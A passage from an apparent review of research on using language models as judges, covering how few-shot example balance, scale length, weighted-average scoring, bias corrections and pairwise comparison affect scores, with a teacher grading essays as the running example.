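The whole jump comes from one set of four examples. That set also had a different mix of questions, with two about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about order and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix is unlikely to matter, because the judge's acceptance rate differed by only about nine points between types of question. But that difference was measured on the items being judged, so it doesn't show how examples of each type affect the judge.

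The order of the examples could also have contributed. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order fixed within each set, but a set with three acceptances is more likely to end with an acceptance than a set with fewer. The last example sometimes has extra influence, as it did in Yoshida's essay experiment. A fairer test would use several sets at each ratio, all with the same types of question, some ending with an acceptance and others with a rejection.

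Llama 3.1 8B behaved in a similar but more extreme way in a later study, *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It judged individual steps of reasoning after seeing 256 to 642 labelled steps, 66% to 95% of them correct, and rejected only two of the 685 wrong steps. A larger and newer model, Qwen3.5 27B, rejected 252 of them under similar conditions. Mo and colleagues did not try balanced examples, so the small model may simply have been unable to recognise wrong steps. Models also did not always follow the majority of their examples. On one of the five tasks, Qwen3.5 9B rejected every step, although 82% of its examples were correct.

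In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled medical images and asked them to diagnose new ones. The share of new images that the models called positive rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples. These models are much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, so size alone does not remove the effect. But relying on how common a disease appears to be makes more sense when an image is hard to diagnose than when an answer can be checked against a key.

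Two studies of text classification found weaker effects. *Beyond Performance* (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral models eight examples for each of many tasks. For most tasks, an uneven mix of labels made little difference unless it was extreme, but the results varied widely between sets of examples. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a test with four labelled film reviews, in which larger models and those trained to follow instructions relied less on the majority label.

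The prompt can also change fewer verdicts when the judge is more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check 600 answers to difficult questions against the correct answers. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. With a long prompt that included examples and detailed instructions, that share fell to 52.4%. But the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, so each made only about 21 mistakes. With the long prompt, the average judge would therefore have accepted about 11 wrong answers instead of 17, and its overall acceptance rate would have fallen by about two percentage points.

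That is far smaller than the 30-point jump in Llama 3.1 8B, which disagreed with people on about a third of the answers. The long prompt also added instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples. But it suggests that the balance of examples matters most when a judge is often unsure, as it may well be with essays and grant proposals.

### Which good example, and which bad one

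A prompt with one good and one bad example is balanced, so Ahmad and colleagues' evidence suggests it should avoid the inflated scores that mostly good examples cause. Adding two more good essays to show different ways of earning a 10 would remove that protection. Nobody has tested whether one example of each kind prevents inflation as well as two of each.

Balancing good and bad examples doesn't determine which ones to use. Ahmad and colleagues also ran the full test sets five times with a single example in the prompt, drawing the example again for each run. Their results are the share of answers the judge accepted, although they call this accuracy.

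| Example in the prompt | Its verdict | NExT-QA answers accepted | MSVD-QA answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.1% | 77.7% |
| Draw 1 | Left out of the comparison by verdict | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| Draw 2 | No | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Draw 3 | Yes | 58.4% | 78.7% |
| Draw 4 | No | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| Draw 5 | Yes | 63.6% | 78.1% |

Changing the example moved the acceptance rate by up to 18.1 points on NExT-QA and 13.7 on MSVD-QA. Testing only the first draw would have shown a gain of 16 points on NExT-QA over using no example. The average gain over all five draws was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance.

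The example's verdict explains only part of this spread. On average, accepted examples gave rates 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA. But on NExT-QA, the accepted example in draw 3 gave a slightly lower rate than the rejected one in draw 2. An example's content seems to have mattered at least as much as its verdict.

The judge may not account for the whole spread, because the answering model also saw the examples in these full runs. An example with a long answer could have led that model to write longer answers, which would match the phrases in NExT-QA better and the single words in MSVD-QA worse. Ahmad and colleagues believe this happened, but that is hard to reconcile with their report that the answers to the 200 validation questions were identical whatever the prompt. They don't estimate how much each model contributed.

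The two balanced sets give cleaner evidence about the judge because it assessed the same answers with both. On NExT-QA, it accepted almost the same share of answers with each set (55.5% and 55.0%), but made 82 mistakes with set A and 69 with set B. On MSVD-QA, it made 74 mistakes with set A and 59 with set B. With only 200 answers per dataset, chance may explain some of the difference, but the judge made more mistakes with set A on both. A judge can therefore accept nearly the same share of answers under two prompts with the same proportion of good examples, but differ in which answers it accepts.

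Using more examples may make the scores depend less on any one of them. With four examples, excluding the set of mostly accepted examples, the acceptance rates on the full test sets differed by only 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA. The variation with a pair may fall between that with one example and that with four. Ahmad and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with at least four draws of examples and reporting the average and the spread. A teacher could similarly score the whole class with four different pairs and average each essay's scores. An essay whose scores differ widely between pairs is a good candidate for marking by hand.

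### From yes or no to a score out of ten

The result would carry over to scores only if a judge treated high and low marks in its examples much as it treats "Yes" and "No". In the nearest test, Yoshida's essay experiment, the number of high, medium and low examples had little effect on scores. The models in that experiment are old, but it still gives reason to doubt that the balance of examples would shift scores as much as it shifted one small model's verdicts.

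The judge would also need to tend to score too high, and many don't. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), a study of essay scoring without examples, concludes that harshness and leniency are traits of particular models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise found that each of their ten models tended to rate sentences either too high or too low. If Ahmad and colleagues' explanation is right, a harsh judge might show the reverse pattern, with extra poor examples lowering its scores and extra good ones making little difference.

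A similar push could have a different effect on a longer scale. A yes/no verdict has only one boundary to cross, while a scale from 1 to 10 has nine, so a push too weak to change most verdicts could still move many scores by a point. Acceptance rates don't rank the answers, so they can't show whether such a push would change the ranking.

Balance is also harder to define on a ten-point scale. A 10 and a 2 are one good example and one bad, but their average is 6, and a strong class might deserve mostly 8s and 9s. Xu and colleagues recommend matching the mix of labels to the cases the model will see, which for that class would mean more good examples than bad. Ahmad and colleagues recommend an even split, but their experiment doesn't fully settle which approach is better. People accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the answers, so an even split was also fairly representative. The set with three rejections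 was much less representative and did no harm, which slightly favours the view that a strong class doesn't need extra good examples.

Comparing averages of the scores out of ten that Lail and Markham collected could answer part of this question. It would show whether a good example alone raises scores, and whether adding a bad one lowers them again.

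## Why so many answers get the same score out of ten

A judge scoring answers out of ten can end up using only three or four different scores. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often this gives a better and a worse answer the same score. They used 5,000 questions, each with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve downloadable judges scored each answer on its own, ten times at temperature 0.7, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The prompts described each score level in words but included no reference examples.

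The preferred answers nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, and the rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 72B and Selene 70B, a model trained specifically for judging, gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong to a judge that has nothing to compare them with.

The table shows how often the preferred answer scored higher, the two answers tied, or the rejected answer scored higher. The last row averages all 12 judges.

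| Judge | Five-point scale: higher / tied / lower | Ten-point scale: higher / tied / lower |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50% / 43% / 7% | 61% / 27% / 12% |
| Selene 70B | 50% / 44% / 6% | 56% / 34% / 10% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36% / 52% / 13% | 39% / 44% / 17% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29% / 62% / 8% | 43% / 40% / 18% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 17% / 69% / 14% | 34% / 34% / 32% |
| Average of 12 | 34% / 53% / 13% | 43% / 36% / 21% |

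The longer scale produced fewer ties with every judge, but the judges agreed with GPT-4 on only about half of the newly separated pairs. On average, ties fell by 17.6 percentage points, while correct orderings rose by 9.4 and wrong ones by 8.2. Llama 3 70B did much better, with correct orderings up 11 points and wrong ones up 4. InternLM2.5 did about as well as chance on these pairs. Some ties may also have been right, since two answers can be about equally good and "correct" here meant matching GPT-4's preference.

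The ten-point prompt printed in the paper contains an instruction to score from 1 to 5 but describes ten levels. The high averages show that either the judges mostly followed the ten levels or the printed version contains a copying error. If the judges received the prompt as printed, it may have added some noise to the ten-point results.

### What a narrow range loses

Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, found a similar pattern in scores for research papers. They gave Google's Gemini Pro the introductions and conclusions of 246 articles from three leading information-systems journals and asked for a quality score from 1 to 10. The scores ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, with an average of 8.3 and a standard deviation of only 0.5.

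They model this as an even squeeze of the full scale into a shorter one. Suppose a judge squeezes everything into the range from 6 to 9. An answer that deserves a score of w then gets:

```
score = 6 + (w − 1) × (9 − 6) / 9
```

| Deserved score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the squeeze | 6.00 | 6.33 | 6.67 | 7.00 | 7.33 | 7.67 | 8.00 | 8.33 | 8.67 | 9.00 |
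| Rounded | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

This judge reduces ten levels of quality to four scores. The effect on a real class can be worse, because most essays are neither excellent nor terrible. In a class of thirty essays, three might deserve a 5, eight a 6, ten a 7, six an 8 and three a 9. The judge would give 24 of them an 8. With the deserved scores, 22% of all possible pairs of essays would tie, compared with 65% under the judge's scores.

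The squeezed scores keep the right order, so all of this loss comes from rounding. In Li, Qin and Sheng's model, two answers are certain to get different scores only if their quality differs by at least the smallest step on the scale, multiplied by nine and divided by the width of the range in use. For a range from 6 to 9, that is three points if the judge gives whole numbers and 0.3 of a point if it gives tenths.

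Gemini may not have compressed its scores as much as in the invented example. All 246 articles had passed peer review at good journals, so a fair judge would also have given most of them high scores. Li, Qin and Sheng had no independent measure of the articles' quality, so they tried a range of assumptions. Under the most extreme, a true average of 9 and a true minimum of 5, the deserved scores would be spread about 1.7 times as widely as Gemini's, compared with three times as widely in the invented example.

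### Favoured numbers on a longer scale

A scale with more steps may recover only some of any detail lost to rounding, because judges don't use all the steps. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) collected 64,000 scores from 1 to 100 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to summaries of news articles. Most of the scores were between 70 and 100, and scores up to 60 were rare. The models also gave 90 and 95 far more often than numbers such as 92.

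The most common scores vary. *CBEval* (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The model also tended to give multiples of five, but the most common score across the study's experiments was 65. A teacher who switched to a 100-point scale could therefore find scores clustered at 65 or at 90, depending on the model and the task.

Newer models than the ones Stureborg and colleagues used show the same limit. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score pairs of answers on a 9-point scale and then on a 99-point one. When they took the most likely score for each answer, 17% of pairs tied on the short scale and 20% on the long one. With Llama 3.1 8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%, but accuracy stayed at 72%.

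Asking for marks on several qualities and adding them up can also give finer scores, but this may not work if the judge gives all the marks in one reply. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score the coherence of a summary and then its factual consistency. The two scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. The second score added almost no information, so a total of the two would have broken few ties. Asking about each quality in a separate prompt might avoid the problem, but it would cost several times as much.

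### A shorter scale

Some evidence favours scales with fewer points. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales. The items came from six collections and included summaries, chatbot answers and pairs of sentences to compare for similarity. The table gives intraclass correlations for absolute agreement, which fall if one group's scores are consistently higher than the other's, even when both rank the items identically. The first column compares the students' average score for each item with the models' average. The other two show how reliable each group's average was.

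| Scale | Models with students | Among students | Among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The models and the students agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, but the gap is small for a sample of only 150 items. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval around 0.853 is about 0.80 to 0.89, although an item-by-item comparison could be more precise.

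The human scores may explain part of the models' apparent weakness as judges on the ten-point scale. The students also scored on all three scales, and they agreed with one another least on the scale from 0 to 10, where the models agreed with one another most. Among the six male students, agreement fell from 0.904 on the five-point scale to 0.836 on the ten-point scale.

The best scale also depended on the task. A scale of 0 to 10 did best for chatbot answers (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5) but worst for summaries (0.463, against 0.582). Stureborg and colleagues had found the opposite for summaries from the same collection. GPT-4's scores had a Kendall's tau with expert ratings of 0.43 on a scale of 1 to 10, 0.34 on 1 to 5 and 0.38 on 1 to 100. The two studies used different models and measures, and Li, Zhao and colleagues had only 25 summaries.

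Rounding may explain some of the disagreement. Stureborg and colleagues asked for whole numbers on these three scales, so their five-point scale forced many summaries to tie. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions, which removes the main drawback of a short scale. Their result gives some support for asking for a score from 0 to 5 with decimals, but not for replacing whole numbers out of ten with whole numbers out of five. They measured agreement, not ties, so we don't know how any of their scales affects bunching.

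### The average of the scores a judge might have given

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, keeps the same scale without rounding to a whole number. Suppose a judge's most likely score is 8 for each of two answers, with the following probabilities for each score.

| Answer | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 | 8.20 |
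| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8 | 7.80 |
| A, after a written explanation | 0.5% | 98% | 1.5% | 8 | 8.01 |
| B, after a written explanation | 1.5% | 98% | 0.5% | 8 | 7.99 |

A's average score is 0.4 points higher if the judge gives its score straight away. If the judge writes an explanation first and puts nearly all its probability on 8, the gap shrinks to 0.02 points and could easily reverse on the next run.

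Wang and colleagues found that the average score helps identify the better answer when the most likely scores tie. In those ties, the average was higher for the better answer 72% of the time with GPT-4o and 69% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the most likely scores differed, they were about as accurate as the averages.

Ties therefore account for nearly all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer, so getting 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs right instead of 50% should add 22% of 17 points, or 3.7 points. The measured gain was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, and the measured gain was 7.1. When Girrbach and colleagues lengthened the scale, the ties that disappeared were resolved correctly only about half the time, though the judges and questions were different.

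Girrbach and colleagues tested the average on more judges. They also tested a second method, in which the score is the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether an answer is good. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten collections of answer pairs, with ties broken at random. For the rank correlations, each judge scored 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the researchers compared its ranking for each question with GPT-5 mini's.

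| Judge | Accuracy: whole-number score | Accuracy: weighted average | Accuracy: probability of "yes" | Rank correlation: whole-number score | Rank correlation: weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 80% | – | – |
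| Qwen2.5 72B | 76% | 71% | 80% | – | – |

The average helped the first three judges but harmed all three Qwen models. Qwen3 14B's ranking was even slightly negatively correlated with GPT-5 mini's. Girrbach and colleagues write that the average consistently matches or beats ordinary scores, but their own results for Qwen contradict this.

They attribute Qwen's failure to poorly calibrated probabilities, but there may be a simpler explanation. Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so a judge about to reply "10" begins with "1". A calculation that uses only the next token, as this one did, would count that as a score of 1 and put some of the best answers at the bottom. Llama 3 and Phi-4 write "10" as a single token. If this is the cause, a scale that stops at 9, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would solve the problem.

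The two methods in this comparison also differed in whether the judges wrote feedback. The judges wrote it before giving a whole-number score, but gave only a score when the researchers calculated the average, so some of the improvement may come from dropping the feedback. Wang and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because both of their methods used the same prompt.

The probability of "yes" worked well for Qwen but lowered Selene's accuracy. Most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so they can rank answers but work poorly as scores. Girrbach and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the judges' internal activity, which reached 80% accuracy with Phi-4 and 78% with Qwen3 14B. Training them requires a downloadable model and answers already labelled good or bad. A user who can't see the probabilities can approximate the average by running the prompt several times, which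 reduced ties in Lail's study from 20% of questions to under 5%.

### Correcting for favoured numbers

Another remedy measures a judge's favourite numbers and then discounts them. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked judges for random numbers within the scoring range. A judge with no favourites would make every number equally likely. They then adjusted the probability of each score when the judge assessed a text:

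```
corrected probability ∝ original probability
                        × (equal share / share in random numbers)^λ
```

The setting λ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose a judge is asked for a random number from 1 to 10 and gives 8 a probability of 40%, and 7 and 9 a probability of 10% each. If it had no preference, every number would get 10%, so 8 is four times as likely as it should be. The judge then scores an answer, putting 30% on 7, 60% on 8 and 10% on 9. With λ at 1, the correction divides the probability of 8 by four and leaves the other two unchanged. After rescaling to total 100%, the probabilities of 7, 8 and 9 are about 55%, 27% and 18%. The most likely score changes from 8 to 7, and the weighted average falls from 7.8 to 7.6.

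Asato and colleagues tested five downloadable models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human scores. All figures use the weighted average, so any gain from the correction is in addition to the gain from averaging. The third column is for the version that also described the scoring task when it asked for random numbers. The last column is for the correction Zhao, Wallace and colleagues devised for GPT-3 in 2021, which measures a model's bias by replacing the text with "N/A".

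| Task and scale | No correction | Random-number correction | "N/A" correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers, 0 to 4 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Coherence of summaries, 1 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of two sentences, 0 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Relatedness of two sentences, 0 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The large gain on sentence similarity comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models improved by about 0.02 on average. The older correction did slightly better on two of the four tasks, so the random numbers are not clearly better.

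The correction barely worked on the helpfulness task, which is the closest to grading answers. Four of the five judges gave most answers a 3 out of 4, although people gave more 4s than 3s. But the judges did not produce 3 especially often when picking numbers at random, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. This suggests that bunching has at least two causes. A judge may produce some numbers too often whatever the task, and it may also barely distinguish between the answers. Discounting overproduced numbers can only help with the first cause.

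The correction also needs access to the probabilities and human-scored items to choose λ. Asato and colleagues used between 208 and 1,500 such items for each task, far more than a teacher with one class is likely to have.

### Could an ideal and a poor example widen the range?

None of these studies compared the spread of scores with and without reference examples. Asato and colleagues list prompts with examples as future work. The argument for examples depends on Girrbach and colleagues' explanation that answers look strong when read alone. A judge that has just read an excellent essay may be less likely to give a competent one a 9.

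There are also reasons to doubt that two examples would spread the scores out. Girrbach and colleagues' prompt described what every score meant, and the scores still bunched near the top. In Thelwall and Mohammadi's test with journal articles, the judges saw an example at each of four levels and still rarely used the lower two. A very poor example could make the bunching worse, because every real essay would look good beside it. The most encouraging evidence is indirect. In the Ant Group experiment, a single low-scoring reference may have broken some of DeepSeek-V3's many ties at full marks.

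Counting the ties under each prompt in Lail's published data would be an easy first test of whether showing the judge one ideal and one poor example spread out its scores, at least for examples the judge had scored itself.

A teacher can run a similar check by having the model score one class's essays with and without the two examples. Fewer ties would not show that the examples helped, because random noise also breaks ties. The teacher could pick 20 pairs of essays that tied without the examples but not with them, using different essays in each pair where possible. The teacher would then decide which essay in each pair is better before seeing which one the model scored higher. If the examples added only noise, the new scores would match the teacher's choices in about ten pairs. Matches in 15 or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

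## Ranking by scores compared with ranking by pairs

A judge's scores can agree fairly well with reference scores overall and still be a poor guide to which of several answers is best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But picking the top-scoring answer to each question gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

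Landesberg calls this percentage recovery:

```
recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks)
           / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)
```

Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking one at random gives an average quality of 0.74. If a judge gives all four the same score, the pick is still random, so the scores bring no improvement on this question, however well they track quality on others.

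The judge's prompt had no reference examples and asked for a number without an explanation. All four answers came from large Llama models, so they were often close in quality. Landesberg used the reference scores from an earlier data release unchanged.

### Why the overall correlation looked better than the choices

Some questions get better answers than others, and a judge's scores can reflect this even if the judge cannot rank the answers to any one question. Here is an invented example with three questions and three answers to each.

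| Question | Reference scores | Judge's scores | Reference score of the judge's pick | Average of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 9, 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 7, 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 4 | 2 | 2 |

Across all nine answers, the judge's scores correlate at 0.91 with the reference scores. Within each question, both the correlation and the recovery are zero.

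Landesberg's data show a milder version of this. Differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each question's average, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27. Five other judges, tested on 500 of the questions, all had the same kind of gap. Their recovery ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2, so 21% isn't typical of every judge.

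A teacher marking thirty essays on one question needs to know how well the model's scores correlate with human scores within that question. A study that pools essays from several tasks may overstate this correlation. A grants officer ranks proposals on different subjects, so a pooled correlation is closer to what they need, although some of it may arise because the model and the human reviewers favour the same subjects.

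The results also depend on the mix of items. Including a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each question raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the four good answers. Similarly, testing a scoring prompt on a few excellent and terrible essays will overstate how well it separates essays of similar quality.

### What pairwise judging recovered

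GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same question tied 67% of the time. The main problem is probably that it gave answers to the same question only a few of those scores. Twenty scores would be enough if the judge spread the answers across them. When Landesberg held the judge's underlying accuracy fixed and rounded its scores to 20 steps, recovery fell only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

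Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, allowing ties, and checked the results against its separate scores for the same pairs.

| Method | Ties | Correct when not tied | Correct, counting a tie as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise judging | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The results in both rows are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. But the difference between the rows is large, and most of it comes from ties. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores differed. Pairwise judging picked a winner in nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time. By a rough calculation, these ties account for 15 to 17 points of the 20-point difference in the fourth column.

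GPT-5 therefore had information about these answers that its scores didn't reflect. Comparing pairs is one way to extract it, but other methods, such as the probability-weighted average, may need less computation. That average broke most of GPT-4o's ties correctly in Wang and colleagues' study. Landesberg did not test it, but found that averaging five scores per answer on 500 questions raised the share of correct picks from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring every answer once, and rescoring only the top two when they were close, reached 51.0% with about 8 calls per question instead of 20.

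Stretching the scores over a wider range afterwards can't produce the same gain, because tied answers stay tied.

A judge that nearly always picks a winner might do so even when neither answer is better. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers and also score each answer separately, repeating each comparison and each score 50 times. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges still chose winners. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can amplify weak or nonexistent preferences. But the experiment had no independent measure of whether the winners were better. Landesberg's tied pairs did have one, and about four in five of the choices were right.

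The advantage disappeared when Landesberg ran a stricter test, in which the judge compared all six possible pairs among four answers.

| Judge | Questions | Recovery from four separate scores | Recovery from all six pairs | Tokens used by pairs, relative to scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 |

The stricter test is weak evidence that scores are better, because its samples are small and it has no confidence intervals. GPT-5's separate scores also recovered 79.8% in this test but only 21.0% in the main study, and Landesberg doesn't explain the difference. Still, the test shows that a gain on single pairs may not carry over to choosing among four answers. In another analysis, combining the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery among four answers from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those questions had verdicts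 on all six pairs.

Pairwise judging also did better in Yu (2026), *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, which used language-model judges to train programs on control tasks such as landing a craft. Comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than separate scores, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge. But the judge did little better than chance on attempts that had failed in nearly the same way.

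### When separate scores did as well

The best evidence for direct scoring comes from a test that gave the models examples. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five downloadable models rate political texts from 1 to 9 for fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional hearings.

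People had already compared these texts in pairs, and Licht and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the comparisons into reference scores. The model gives every text a strength, z, and assumes that the chance of text i beating text j is:

```
P(i beats j) = e^z_i / (e^z_i + e^z_j)
```

A text one unit stronger than another should win 73% of the time, and a text two units stronger should win 88% of the time. The model finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Licht and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders, then used the same method to turn the judges' own pairwise verdicts into scores.

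The table gives rank correlations with the reference scores for the smaller Llama model and the largest Qwen model. The separate scores are probability-weighted averages.

| Judge | Texts | Separate scores, no examples | Separate scores, five examples | Pairs, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey answers | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Advertisements | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
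| Llama 3.1 8B | Hearings | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Survey answers | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Advertisements | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Hearings | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

With five examples, separate scores ranked the texts better than pairwise comparisons did in every row, though the differences on the survey answers are small enough to be due to chance. The reference scores came from pairwise comparisons, which should, if anything, have given pairs an advantage. Pairs also required far more calls to the model. The survey collection has 334 texts and 6,489 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes about 13,000 calls, compared with 334 for separate scores.

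The weighted average seems to have been essential. Licht and colleagues found that ranking by pairs worked better than ranking by scores when they used the judge's scores directly, because the scores bunched together.

In the same experiment, five randomly chosen reference examples improved the ranking in all six rows of the table. The team also tried choosing examples at fixed points along the scale, which is similar to showing the model a 10 and a 2, but this did not consistently work better than choosing at random.

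Examples sometimes improved a model's ranking but made its scores less accurate. On the hearings, they raised Llama 3.1 8B's rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.61, but its typical error more than doubled, from 0.16 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 72B's error also rose, from 0.21 to 0.29. Examples like these could help a teacher who wants to rank students but hurt one who applies a fixed pass mark.

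### Finer scales and ranked lists

*Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues at Thomson Reuters, 2025) tested whether earlier comparisons had been unfair to direct scoring by using scales with too few points. Models judged how relevant documents were to a search, either by scoring each document separately or by putting a list of documents in order. The study used lists rather than pairs, but both let the model see items side by side.

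The table shows the team's NDCG@10 results for GPT-4o, averaged over ten public collections. NDCG@10 is higher when the most relevant documents come near the top of the first ten results, and a perfect order scores 1.

| Method | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Scores with 2 levels | 0.527 |
| Scores with 3 levels | 0.558 |
| Scores with 5 levels | 0.568 |
| Scores with 7 levels | 0.574 |
| Scores with 11 levels (0 to 10) | 0.571 |
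| Ordering lists | 0.585 |

Scoring on eleven levels instead of two closed about three-quarters of the gap. The prompt described what each level meant, and the judge gave whole numbers, so this improvement didn't depend on token probabilities.

Across four models and the ten collections, lists were significantly better in only 9 of 40 combinations. The methods may still have differed in the other 31. GPT-4o did better with lists than with the 11-level scale on nine of the ten collections, though often by a tiny margin.

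Godfrey and colleagues also worried that the models might have seen the public collections in training, which could make both methods look equally good. To check, they built two private collections of tax documents. Ranking in lists was significantly better on these collections in all but one case, although the advantage was slim for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also used about 3.4 times as many tokens as the other method.

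Seeing documents together did not reliably improve the scores themselves. In one version, the model scored each document while putting the list in order. Compared with scores given to documents one at a time, these scores were significantly better at separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones in 10 of the 40 combinations, but significantly worse in at least 15.

### A recent test with ratings from 0 to 10

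In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) compared the two methods using a newer judge, GPT-5.4 mini. Their data were debates from a Reddit forum where people say which replies changed their minds. The judge either rated each exchange from 0 to 10 on 29 features, such as concrete illustrations and confrontational tone, or compared exchanges in pairs on the same features. A simple statistical model then used the results to predict which of two replies had persuaded the original poster.

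Ranking by 0-to-10 ratings was 62.6% accurate, and ranking by pairs was 61.4% accurate. Both figures have 95% intervals of more than three points either side, so the test shows no difference between the methods. A difference would also be hard to detect with this test, since counting the words in each reply gave 59.3% accuracy.

Comparing pairs did keep the features more distinct. With 16 features, the pairwise scores varied in about eight independent ways and the ratings in six or seven. This fits Stureborg and colleagues' finding that a judge scoring several qualities in one reply tends to give them nearly the same score. Pairs may therefore be more useful for giving separate marks for argument and style than for giving one overall mark.

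Arnaudo and colleagues also ranked school essays, using only comparisons between pairs. Four judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, each compared 100 essays by learners of English, with every essay in 40 comparisons. Their rankings correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.92. On persuasive essays, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.86. These correlations are high, but the team picked essays evenly from across the range of human scores, which makes ranking easier. The team also did not test direct scoring for comparison.

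The essay test also measured how much the judges favoured an essay for being shown first or second. Some judges favoured the first essay and others the second, and the strength of the preference varied. The largest coefficient was 2.6 on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, so a judge with that bias would choose the essay in the favoured position 93% of the time when the two were equally good. Arnaudo and colleagues estimated this bias and corrected for it. A user without a statistical model to do this can show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

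### What could explain the split

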